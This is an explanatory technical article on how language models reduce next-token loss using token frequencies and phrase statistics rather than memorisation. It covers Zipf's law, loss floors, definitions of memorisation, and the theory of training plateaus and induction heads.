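# How word frequencies and phrases let sequence models lower their loss without memorising

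## Two ways to predict the next token: general statistics and stored sequences

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. A token can be a word, part of a word or an arbitrary symbol such as a random letter. Large language models are sequence models, and their training begins with this task. A model can improve its predictions in two ways. It can learn regularities that hold across the data, for instance that "the" is a common word and that "for" often follows "thanks". Or it can store particular sequences from its training data. Both methods improve the same score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one a model has used. This makes it harder to measure how much private text a model has stored, or how much information fits into its weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the network).

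### The task and the score

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the fragment "So long and thanks for". Given those five words, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, here "all", so nobody has to label the text.

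The score is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For "all" that is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (1.18 bits if the logarithm has base 2). Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53 nats. Over a sequence with T predictions the loss is the average,

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

and training adjusts the weights to lower it. A model that puts all its probability on the correct token pays nothing. A model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens pays ln V at every position.

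"All" is also the next word in the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. A model could therefore reach the same loss of 0.82 nats on "all" either by storing the title or by learning that English speakers often say "thanks for all".

### Why text has common words and common phrases

Words in natural text differ enormously in frequency. According to Zipf's law, the r-th most common word appears roughly 1/r as often as the most common one, so the tenth appears about a tenth as often as the first. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, gives the general form f(r) ∝ 1/r^α, with α close to 1. A few words such as "a", "the" and "I" account for most of a text, while a very large number of words, such as "accordion" and "ravioli", are rare. The law is only approximate, and Piantadosi prefers the term "near-Zipfian" because even the most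 frequent words deviate from the curve in systematic ways. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books and found that one version fitted more than 40 per cent of them over the whole range of frequencies.

Linguists disagree about what causes Zipf's law. Piantadosi lists more than a dozen derivations and argues that, because so many different assumptions lead to the law, deriving it is weak evidence for any of them. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, offers an explanation that at least makes the skew intuitive. Word classes differ greatly in size. In a corpus of spoken Dutch, five articles supply 6 per cent of all words and 91,762 nouns share 13 per cent, so the average article is more than 8,000 times as common as the average noun. Within a class, meaning matters: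 "thing" applies to more objects than "submarine", so people use it more. Lestrade gets a Zipf-like curve only by combining the two effects. Small grammatical words account for much of the pattern. Without them, according to *Non-Zipfian Distribution of Stopwords or Function Words and Subset Selection Models* (2026), the remaining words no longer follow the law strictly.

The order of letters and words in a text also has structure. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) uses the term redundancy for the constraint that statistical structure places on a text. Its examples include the high frequency of E and the strong tendency of H to follow T. Words also limit what can come next. After "thanks for", the next word can be "all", "the" or "your", but it is almost never "went".

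The usual tool for describing this is the n-gram, a run of n tokens. Single tokens are unigrams and pairs are bigrams. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) describes an n-gram model as one that predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it. A unigram model therefore ignores the context and gives "all" a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. A bigram model uses only the previous token, "for", and calculates the probability of "all" by dividing the count of "for all" by the count of "for".

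Most language models read parts of words, and the skew in word frequencies carries over to these parts. Byte-pair encoding, a very common way of splitting text into tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. It depends on phrase structure from the first step, since it only works if some pairs are more common than others. Berman and Stapleton (2026) find in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* that token frequencies come closer to Zipf's law with more merges.

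### What uniform sampling removes

If the text is replaced with uniform data, each token is drawn independently from a fixed set of V tokens, each with probability 1/V. The unigram table is then flat, and so is every row of the bigram table, because the previous token carries no information about the next. The same holds for longer runs. No rule can bring the expected loss on a fresh sequence below ln V. A model can go lower on a training sequence, but only by storing something about that sequence. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) train models on random strings in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* for this reason, since a model can then only guess from the distribution or memorise.

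Uniformity removes common tokens, and independence removes phrases. Tokens drawn independently from a skewed distribution form no phrases, but some tokens are still more common than others. In the repeating sequence a, b, c, a, b, c, each letter makes up a third of the tokens, so a unigram table doesn't help, but the previous letter determines the next one.

Even when the data are uniform, a model can learn a little besides the sequences themselves. Speicher and colleagues mostly use strings of up to 26 different letters, while their models' vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a model can lower its loss by learning which few tokens ever occur. Some tokens will also be more frequent than others by chance in a finite sample. Piantadosi notes that even if all words were equally probable, a plot of their counts by rank in any given corpus would show a convincing downward slope.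 Taking the ranks from one half of the corpus and the frequencies from the other flattens the slope. A model that fits these chance differences has stored something about its training set, since they will not recur in a new sample.

The sampling must also be uniform over the units that the model predicts. If someone types at random, choosing each character from 26 letters and a space with equal probability, the frequencies of the "words" between the spaces are far from uniform, because each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) shows that this skew does not match that of real text.

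### What counts as memorisation

Memorisation here means storing information about particular training sequences beyond what the general patterns in the data provide. A statistical shortcut is a rule that uses token frequencies or short phrases to lower the loss without identifying the particular training sequence.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turn the first idea into a quantity. They separate generalisation, which is information about the process that generates the data, from unintended memorisation, which is information about one specific dataset. Let X be the dataset, Θ a reference model that stands for the data-generating process, and Θ̂ the trained model. Then

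unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

where H is the entropy, the number of bits it still takes to describe the data. The difference is what the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. For a single sequence they estimate both terms from the models' probabilities, and for the second term they use whichever model does better. The estimate then comes down to log₂(p_trained / p_reference) if the trained model does better, and zero if it does not. Suppose the reference model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the trained model gives it 0.88. The trained model has memorised one bit about that token. On uniform data the reference is the uniform distribution itself, so the whole saving counts as memorisation.

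A simpler and widely used test checks for verbatim recall. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) prompts a model with the beginning of a training example and counts the example as memorised if the model reproduces the rest word for word. Morris and colleagues object that output alone proves little, since a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. The two definitions can also give different results for Adams's title. A model that completes it exactly passes the verbatim test. But many people quote the title, so a reference model trained on broad enough data would complete it too, and by the other definition the trained model might have memorised almost nothing.

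Other papers use the term "memorisation" even less consistently. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses "local memorization" for reliance on frequent continuations of the last few tokens, which is a statistical shortcut in the terms above. The survey *SoK* (2023) defines memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, and says that no clear line separates memorisation from generalisation. The definition from Morris and colleagues still has this problem but makes it explicit, because the line depends on the choice of reference model.

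### Two things called counting

Researchers say that a model "counts" tokens in two senses, and the mechanisms have little in common.

One way to predict the next token is to use a fixed frequency table stored in the weights. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) uses tables of this sort, computed once from the entire training data. For single tokens, *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes a convenient place to keep the table, the bias in the model's last layer. This layer gives every token a score, adds a constant called a bias, and converts the results into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If each token's bias equals the logarithm of its frequency in the corpus, and the rest of the network contributes nothing, the output is exactly the unigram distribution.

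The other is a tally of the tokens in the current context. The weights then hold a procedure for counting, and the counts start from zero with each new sequence. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, give formulas for it. With k possible tokens, a unigram tally predicts token j with probability

(occurrences of j so far) / (tokens so far),

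and a bigram tally, when the current token is i, predicts j with probability

(1 + times j has followed i) / (k + times i has had a successor).

The added 1 and k keep unseen pairs from getting probability zero. Take the context a b a c a b a, with three possible tokens. The unigram tally gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In the bigram tally, "a" has been followed by b twice and c once, so the probabilities of a, b and c after "a" are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. A fixed table would give the same probabilities after every "a" in every sequence, but the tally updates them as the context changes, so it also works on sequences whose statistics never occurred in training.

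A model can also combine statistics stored in its weights with statistics from the context. In what Park and colleagues call retrieval, the weights hold several bigram tables from training, and the model uses the statistics of the context to infer which table probably produced it. The prediction is an average of the tables, weighted by how well each one fits the context. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) calls the statistics in the weights "global" and those from the context "in-context".

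### Skewed targets and skewed exposure

Target skew means that some tokens are the correct answer more often than others, as in natural text. Speicher and colleagues produce it in some of their strings by making the letter "a" more likely than the other 25, which are equally likely. A model can then predict the next letter better than by treating all 26 as equally likely, without storing any part of the string.

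Exposure skew means that some whole facts or examples appear in training more often than others. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, build this skew into one of their datasets. Their facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), and the model must predict the third item from the first two. They rank the N facts and repeat them according to a Zipf distribution, so that the fact at rank i appears N/i times per training step, rounded up. In their smallest dataset, which has 45 facts, the top fact appears 45 times per step, the second 23 times and the third 15 times.

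Repetition gives a model more practice on the common facts but no rule for working out the rare ones. The two kinds of skew can't be fully separated, though. Those 45 facts appear 221 times in total per step, and the answer to the most common fact is the correct output at least a fifth of the time, so a model could lower its average loss by favouring that answer. This effect shrinks as the number of facts grows, and it doesn't help with Basareh and colleagues' test, which requires the right answer to every fact, including the rarest. Natural text has both kinds of skew, since "all" is a common word and Adams's title is a much-repeated phrase.

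### When a statistic is a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is usually a signal that fits the training data and replaces the computation the designer wanted. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) deliberately includes such signals. The signal predicts the answer during training, but the researchers remove that relationship at test time while keeping the task's appearance the same, so a model that relies on the signal makes mistakes.

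Word frequencies carry over to new text. "The" will be about as common in next year's newspapers as in last year's, so a model that has learned its frequency will predict next year's newspapers better. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* points out that the unigram distribution is the best possible prediction when there is no context, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes it as a reliable baseline when uncertainty is high. Some engineers supply the statistics directly. In *The COUNT* (2026), a frozen table lists the most frequent continuations of many short runs of tokens, and the system feeds the relevant entries into the language model along with the text.

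General statistics, such as the frequencies of words and phrases, are part of what a model should learn to predict new text. They are a shortcut only relative to some other goal, such as exact recall or learning a rule that uses the whole context. For exact recall, knowing that "France" is a common answer does not help a model match every city to its country. Edelman and colleagues study a task where context matters. They generate each training sequence from its own random bigram table, so good predictions depend on the previous token. A unigram tally, which counts how often each token has appeared in the sequence, lowers the loss on this task but ignores the order of the tokens, and they call it simple but inadequate. The same tally would have been the right rule if the tokens in each sequence had been independent.

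## How far the loss can fall before anything is memorised

The lowest loss that a rule can reach using only part of the context is its loss floor. Comparing a model's loss with these floors shows how much of the model's improvement general statistics could explain.

### The loss floors in order

Start with a model that ignores the context and gives token k the same probability qₖ at every position. If token k makes up a share pₖ of the data, the model's average loss is

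−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy of the token frequencies. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses this kind of argument to prove that no unigram model can achieve a loss below the entropy of the token distribution.

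A uniform guess sets every qₖ to 1/V and has a loss of ln V on any data. The best unigram table sets q equal to p and has a loss of H(p). Knowing the frequencies therefore saves

ln V − H(p).

On uniform data this is zero, because p is already 1/V for every token.

A bigram table has a row of probabilities for each possible previous token, and the same argument applies to each row. Its floor is the average entropy of the rows, weighted by how common each previous token is:

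H(next | previous) = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) ln p(j|i).

Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, points out that this conditional entropy can never exceed the unigram entropy. The two are equal when the previous token carries no information about the next one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the bigram entropy as the best possible score when measuring how closely a transformer matches the bigram table during training.

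The lowest loss a model can reach without memorising falls as it uses more context. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon calculated this limit for short contexts, using the 26 letters of English. A uniform guess has a loss of 4.70 bits per letter, single-letter frequencies bring it down to 4.14, pairs to 3.56 and triples to about 3.3. The figure for triples is the least reliable, partly because of sampling error. Shannon also ran experiments in which people guessed the next letter, and estimated from them that statistical effects reaching back 100 letters bring the entropy down to about one bit per letter.

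Nobody has found where the floor on the loss stops falling for ordinary prose as the context grows. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models. The loss per character on web text was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the floor, which may be lower. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how quickly the floors fall. They also had to use trained models, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length and soon becomes too large to count. In their account, the gap between the floor for n tokens of context and the floor for unlimited context shrinks in proportion to n^−γ, where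 γ is 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, doubling the context removes about 20 per cent of the remaining gap for TinyStories and 17 per cent for Wikipedia.

These floors all describe the source of the text. A training set is a finite sample from that source, and the loss on the sample can go lower. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups every occurrence of the same context in the training set and counts the tokens that follow. The lowest possible training loss is the conditional entropy of those counts. If every context is distinct, each has exactly one next token and the entropy is zero. A model with finite weights can only approach zero loss, because its last layer always gives the other tokens a little probability. In real text, many contexts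 recur with different continuations. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which could precede "doctor" or "lawyer", and no amount of storage can bring the loss to zero there.

Contexts in uniform data become distinct within a few tokens. With 1,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁵ different runs of five, so a training set of a million tokens will almost certainly not contain the same run twice. A table listing which token followed each run of five in that training set would predict practically every training token perfectly and would be useless on any other data. The exceptions are the opening tokens of separate sequences, since all sequences start from the same empty context. An n-gram table with a large enough n therefore stores the training set, even though each entry looks like a statistic.

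### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of 1,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1. This is slightly steeper than real text: Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two standard datasets. The word at rank k has probability 1/(kZ), where Z = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.485. Its negative log-probability is ln Z + ln k, so the entropy is

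H(p) = ln Z + (1/Z) Σ (ln k)/k = 2.01 + 3.18 = 5.19 nats.

Berman and Stapleton derive an equivalent formula. A uniform guess has a loss of ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, so the frequencies alone remove 1.72 nats, or a quarter of the loss. The result depends somewhat on the exponent. At 0.94, the floor would be 5.46 nats instead of 5.19. The formula is approximate on real text. When Berman and Stapleton fitted the law to the middle ranks of a collection of newsgroup posts, where it holds best, their estimate came within about 10 per cent of the measured entropy.

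Now add phrases. Suppose that some words always have the same word after them, roughly as "Los" nearly always comes before "Angeles". The second word of a phrase never opens another phrase, and all the other words are independent draws from the Zipf distribution. If a third of those draws open a phrase, then a quarter of all positions hold a second word that the first one fixes completely. A model that knows the phrases has no loss at these positions and a loss of 5.19 at the rest:

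¾ × 5.19 + ¼ × 0 = 3.89 nats.

The loss has fallen from 6.91 to 3.89 without the model storing any information about a particular training sequence. The unigram floor for this new text depends on which words end the phrases, but the 3.89 figure does not.

Uniform data with the same 1,000 tokens has no frequencies or phrases to learn. If a model stores a fraction f of the correct next tokens perfectly and guesses uniformly at the rest, its loss is (1 − f) × 6.91. It has to store 44 per cent of the targets to reach a loss of 3.89, which a model that learns frequencies and phrases from non-uniform data can reach without storing any.

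If the reference model is the true source of the data, then by Morris and colleagues' measure the first model has memorised nothing and the second has memorised about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token. The models also differ on a fresh sample, where the first model's loss stays at 3.89 while the second's goes back up to 6.91 or higher.

### What each route costs

A frequency table helps at every position in the data, while a stored label helps at one. Kim gives a bound that makes it possible to compare them. It takes at most about

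N·H(p) + V log₂ N

bits to describe a text of N tokens, where H(p) is now in bits. The first term covers the text itself, encoded with the help of the token frequencies. The second covers the frequency table, with log₂ N bits for each count. The table has to be included only once, but its benefit grows with every token.

In a million tokens of the Zipf example, the word-frequency table takes about 20,000 bits and saves 2.48 million. Such a table saves more bits than it takes up once the text is longer than roughly 5,000 tokens. A list of the phrases, which records each word's fixed follower if it has one, adds at most about 10,000 bits, so some 30,000 bits are enough to bring the loss down to 3.89. To reach the same loss on a million uniform tokens, a model must store about 436,000 labels at 10 bits each, or 4.35 million bits, which is 145 times as much. Doubling the data doubles the number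 of labels but hardly enlarges the table or the list.

The same calculation works on a real corpus. Kim takes 46 gigabytes of educational web text, splits it into tokens using byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 196,000, and describes it in 10.2 gigabytes using the token frequencies alone. By the formula, the frequency table takes up less than one megabyte. Some of the reduction comes from byte-pair encoding, which has already turned common runs of letters into single tokens.

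Storing phrase statistics takes many more numbers for real text than in the example. One of Enoch and Dohmatob's datasets, WikiText-2, has 33,277 distinct tokens, so a complete bigram table would need 1.1 billion entries, more than 500 for every token of text in the dataset. Most of these pairs never occur, and a model may be able to compress the table. Enoch and Dohmatob analyse one way to do this, which passes information about the previous token through a narrow layer of fixed random features. For Zipf exponents below 1 and very large vocabularies, they find that the error falls appreciably only if the layer's width grows in proportion to the vocabulary. A trained layer might do better. Still, a small model may be unable to store all the bigram statistics of its data, so failing to reach the bigram floor doesn't show that it makes no use of them.

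In *Next-token prediction capacity*, Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove that a transformer with k weights can match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most about k/(V − 1) distinct contexts. They also show that a single-layer transformer can reach this limit up to a constant factor, and in an experiment they trained one of about that size down to the entropy floor. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the limit is roughly one context per thousand weights. But an arbitrary distribution contains far more information than a single correct token, which takes 10 bits. Experiments on random sequences have measured how many such bits a trained network holds per weight.

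The training loss doesn't count the bits needed to store the weights. Storing a uniformly random token takes 10 bits in the weights and lowers the loss by 10 bits, so the total description of the data gets no shorter. A network with spare capacity can therefore lower its loss by storing labels even when this doesn't compress the data. The number of bits it must store begins to matter when capacity or training time runs short.

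### What a model can gain on uniform data without storing sequences

Only memorisation lowers the loss on uniform data, with the two exceptions mentioned earlier. A model can learn which tokens are in use, and it can fit chance differences in their frequencies. If only ℓ of the V tokens in the vocabulary occur, learning which ones lowers the floor from ln V to ln ℓ. For a model with 50,000 tokens and strings made of 26 letters, like those of Speicher and colleagues, the floor drops from 10.82 to 3.26 nats, or by 70 per cent. This drop can distort estimates of memorisation. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over all 50,000 tokens, the trained model will seem to have memorised 7.56 nats per token when it has only learned which 26 tokens occur.

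Chance differences are worth much less. Let p̂ₖ be the observed share of token k among N tokens. A model that learns these shares gains KL(p̂‖p), which for small fluctuations is about ½ Σ (p̂ₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ. The average of (p̂ₖ − pₖ)² is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, so the average gain per token is

½ Σ (1 − pₖ)/N = (V − 1)/(2N).

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, discuss the same quantity as a standard correction for entropies calculated from samples, which come out too low on average. For a million tokens and a vocabulary of 1,000, the correction is 0.0005 nats. For a string of 1,024 random letters it is 0.012 nats, which is tiny compared with ln 26. The approximation needs N to be much larger than V, and Arora and colleagues warn that entropies calculated directly from the counts become unreliable when N is much smaller than V.

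This gain counts as memorisation, though the model memorises only a summary of the training set. On new data, such a model does slightly worse than a uniform guess.

The effect is no longer negligible for pairs of tokens. A bigram table has V rows with V − 1 free entries each, so the gain is roughly V(V − 1)/(2N), or half a nat per token for a million uniform tokens and a vocabulary of 1,000. Anyone who built and tested the table on the same data would seem to find phrases where there are none. Scheibner and colleagues met the same problem when they measured correlations between distant characters in real text. The error grows with the square of the alphabet size, and they needed around a billion samples for an alphabet of 93 characters.

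### Signs of each route

The two routes affect the loss on rare tokens very differently. In the Zipf example without phrases, a model that uses the unigram table has a loss of 2.01 nats on the most common word and 8.92 on the rarest, compared with 6.91 for a uniform guess. The loss is higher than under a uniform guess for 867 of the 1,000 words, but the average is still lower because the other 133 words make up 73 per cent of the text.

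Kim found a similar trade-off in trained models with 85 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). When the vocabulary grew from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, which made the token frequencies more uneven, the overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats per word, but the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40. The improvement came from the 2,500 most common words, which made up about three quarters of the text. Making the model larger instead lowered the loss on common words without raising it on rare ones.

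Memorising a label removes all the loss at that position, so it lowers the loss most where the token is rare. In the example, it removes 8.92 nats for the rarest word and 2.01 for the most common. Unexpectedly good predictions of rare tokens are therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but not proof of it, since a rare surname is easy to predict once it has appeared earlier in the same document.

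Exact recall depends on how the stored labels are arranged. If the 44 per cent of labels stored in the uniform example make up complete sequences, the model can reproduce 44 per cent of its training sequences word for word. If they are scattered at random, it gets ten tokens in a row right about once in 4,000 attempts. The loss is 3.89 in both cases, but a test for verbatim recall would miss nearly all the memorisation when the labels are scattered.

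Training also follows a different course on text than on uniform data. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) both found that networks trained on text match single-token frequencies first and longer patterns later. On uniform data, the loss has no plateau below the logarithm of the number of tokens in use.

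The table gives the predictions for two idealised models, one that uses only general statistics and one that only stores its training data. Real models use both general statistics and stored data.

| | Frequencies and phrases only | Stored sequences only |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Stops at the floor for the statistics used: 3.89 nats in the phrase example, ln V on uniform data | Can approach zero on any data, if the contexts are distinct and the model is large enough |
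| Held-out loss | Close to the training loss, if the sample is large | No better than a uniform guess, and worse if the model confidently predicts stored tokens in the wrong places |
| Exact recall | Common phrases only | Whole training sequences, including random ones, if the stored tokens are adjacent |
| Plateaus | Possible pauses near the unigram and bigram floors | On uniform data, a possible pause at the logarithm of the number of tokens in use, then a fall as storage begins |
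| Rare tokens | Often worse than a uniform guess, unless a phrase gives them away | As good as on common tokens, for the sequences stored |

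## Theory of why simple statistics are learned first

A loss floor measures how well a rule can predict, but it doesn't show whether a network will learn that rule or why training would pause there. The explanation has to come from gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network. Each step calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain gradient descent, the size of each move is proportional to the gradient, so weights with large gradients change fastest. Early in training on text, many of those weights encode token frequencies.

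### The first steps

Let zₖ be the last layer's score for token k, including its bias. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities qₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). If the correct token is t, the loss is

−ln qₜ = −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its derivative with respect to zₖ is qₖ − 1 when k is the correct token and qₖ when it is not. The network adds the same bias at every position, so the gradient for the bias is the average of these derivatives over the whole training set:

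gradient for the bias of k = average predicted probability of k − actual frequency of k.

In the earlier example of 1,000 words with Zipf frequencies, an untrained network guesses almost uniformly, giving every word a probability of about 0.001. The most common word has a frequency of 0.134, so the gradient for its bias is −0.133 and gradient descent raises the bias. The rarest word has a frequency of 0.00013 and a gradient of +0.0009, so its bias falls, but about 150 times more slowly. In total, 133 biases rise and 867 fall. If nothing else in the network changes, they stop moving when the predicted probabilities match the actual word frequencies (the unigram table). On uniform data, every frequency already equals the predicted 1/V, so the biases don't move except in response to chance differences.

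Memorising a single token produces a much weaker gradient. Suppose a weight affects the prediction in only one context, which occurs once in a million training tokens. Only that position contributes to the average, so the gradient can't exceed 0.000001. This comparison is rough because real networks share weights between contexts. But sharing helps a common word far more than a random label, because the updates for "the" add up across the dataset, while those for unrelated random labels partly cancel.

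The weights that connect the rest of the network to the scores behave similarly. Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, calculate the gradient for a model with a single layer of such weights, all starting at zero. The first step moves the weights for token k in the direction pₖx̄ₖ − x̄/V, where x̄ is the average input to the layer and x̄ₖ is the average input at positions where k comes next. This can be rearranged as

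(pₖ − 1/V) x̄ + pₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄).

The first part contains only the frequency of token k. The second part reflects how the contexts of k differ from other contexts, and it is also larger for common tokens.

### How statistics enter a transformer's weights

If the input simply marks which token came last, the formula turns into a bigram table. The weight from previous token i to next token k moves in proportion to

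pᵢ p(k|i) − pᵢ/V.

The row for token i in this table changes only when i appears, whereas the biases change at every position. If the tokens are independent, the row for the 100th most common word in the Zipf example changes about 750 times more slowly than the biases. A network with output biases therefore learns the overall frequencies before most of the bigram table.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, prove that the bigram table above also appears inside a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer's attention matrices set how much weight each earlier position gets, its value matrices set what information to take from that position, and its output matrix turns the result into scores. After s steps of gradient descent with learning rate η (the factor that sets the step size), the output matrix is approximately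 sη times the bigram table. The value matrices grow only in proportion to η², and the attention matrices to η⁴.

These powers follow from how the parts depend on each other. All the matrices start at or near zero, but the output matrix has a sizeable gradient from the start. A value matrix affects the loss only through the output matrix, so its gradient stays close to zero until the output matrix has grown. The gradients of the attention matrices stay small until both the output and value matrices have grown. The value matrices combine the bigram table with a broader statistic, which records how often one token appears anywhere before another. In the children's stories that Im and colleagues use, this statistic links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

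For a three-layer model reading 200 tokens at a time, with a learning rate of 0.005, the proof's conditions hold for only the first five training steps. The approximation lasted much longer in practice. At that learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. At ten times the learning rate, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00, the loss from guessing uniformly over the model's 3,000 words, to 5.35. These models had no feed-forward layers, which ordinary transformers have between their attention layers. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model, Im and colleagues found strong agreement with the formulas early in training, then a gradual drift away from them.

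### Plateaus in the Markov chain task

The formulas describe how training starts, but they don't explain why a network would later plateau and then suddenly improve. Edelman and colleagues study this using their task in which every sequence comes from its own random bigram table. Each sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that the next token depends only on the current one. A table fixed in the weights is useless here because the bigram probabilities change with every sequence, so the model has to count within the context.

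The best strategy is the bigram tally, and a transformer needs two layers of attention to compute it. Take the earlier sequence a b a c a b a. In the first layer, each position fetches the token just before it, so the first b now carries the information that it followed an a. In the second layer, the final a looks for positions that followed an a. It finds b, c and b, and averages them to get probabilities of 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. Edelman and colleagues call this arrangement a statistical induction head. Networks trained on the task reach it in stages:

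1. At first the model gives every token roughly the same probability.
2. The loss drops quickly to that of the unigram tally. It then improves only slightly for a long time.
3. The loss drops sharply again, close to the best possible value, as the model switches to the bigram tally.

During the plateau, the model's loss matches that of the unigram tally, and its predicted probabilities are also closer to the unigram tally's than to the bigram tally's. A one-layer transformer's loss never drops a second time. When the next token depends on the previous two, the model goes through four stages, the last of which matches a trigram tally.

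A useful statistical shortcut can delay a model from learning a better rule. Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps or delays learning the bigram tally by changing the training data so that the unigram tally was no better than a uniform guess, while the previous token was still informative. The models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when evaluated on the original kind of data.

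A gradient calculation by Edelman and colleagues suggests why a transformer learns unigram statistics before bigram statistics. They simplify the transformer to two sets of weights. One sets how far back to look from each earlier position, and the other compares the token found there with the current token. To tally bigrams, the model must look back one place and accept only matching tokens, whereas to tally unigrams it looks back zero places and accepts every token. In the first step of gradient descent, the comparison weights move towards the bigram tally, because those for matching tokens grow about four times as fast as those for different tokens. But the look-back weights favour zero places at first, and looking back one place becomes dominant only in the second step. Until then, the model is close to the unigram tally if the comparison weights have hardly changed.

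They prove this only for sequences with two possible tokens and for a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. They also prove that two steps are enough to reach the bigram tally, but only if the second step uses specially chosen, more informative sequences. In experiments, the stripped-down model spends far less time at the unigram tally than a real transformer does, if it stops there at all. The calculation therefore explains the direction of early training better than it explains the length of the plateau.

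### Why training slows at a simple solution

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the long pauses in training by the shape of the loss surface. It studies sequences in which the next token depends on the previous n − 1, and shows that each simpler solution, which uses a tally based on fewer previous tokens, is a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero.

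The reason resembles what happened with the biases. Once the predicted frequencies match the actual ones, the biases stop moving, even though most individual predictions are still poor. The errors cancel on average. Varre and colleagues write the gradient for any weight θ as the average over all contexts of

Σⱼ (predicted probability of j − true probability of j) × (change in ln predicted probability of j per unit of θ).

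A model that has learned only how often each token occurs (the unigram frequencies) gives too little probability to tokens that usually follow the current one and too much to others. These errors can change a weight only if the weight's effect on the prediction also depends on the current token. At the solutions that Varre and colleagues construct, small changes to the weights have no such effect, because the attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) that would fetch the relevant tokens are switched off. The errors therefore average out to zero.

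The result holds for any number of tokens and any n, but it rests on several idealisations:

- The transformer has two layers and only attention. Its first layer chooses positions without regard to the tokens there, the second layer's value matrix is fixed, and the vectors that represent the tokens are all at right angles to each other.
- The gradient is an average over unlimited data, with no penalty on large weights.
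- The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights. In shorter sequences the tallies are noisy estimates, and some gradient remains.

The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches any of these points, visits them in order of length or stays at them for a particular time. Varre and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that the curvature of the loss surface or the randomness of training eventually moves the model on from each point. The missing proof of order matters because, under further assumptions, they find that tallies which skip tokens, such as one using only the token two places back, can be stationary too.

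Their experiments do show an order. They trained the two-layer model on sequences of 32 tokens in which the next token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention over all earlier tokens. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one shifted to the token before that, and the loss dropped again.

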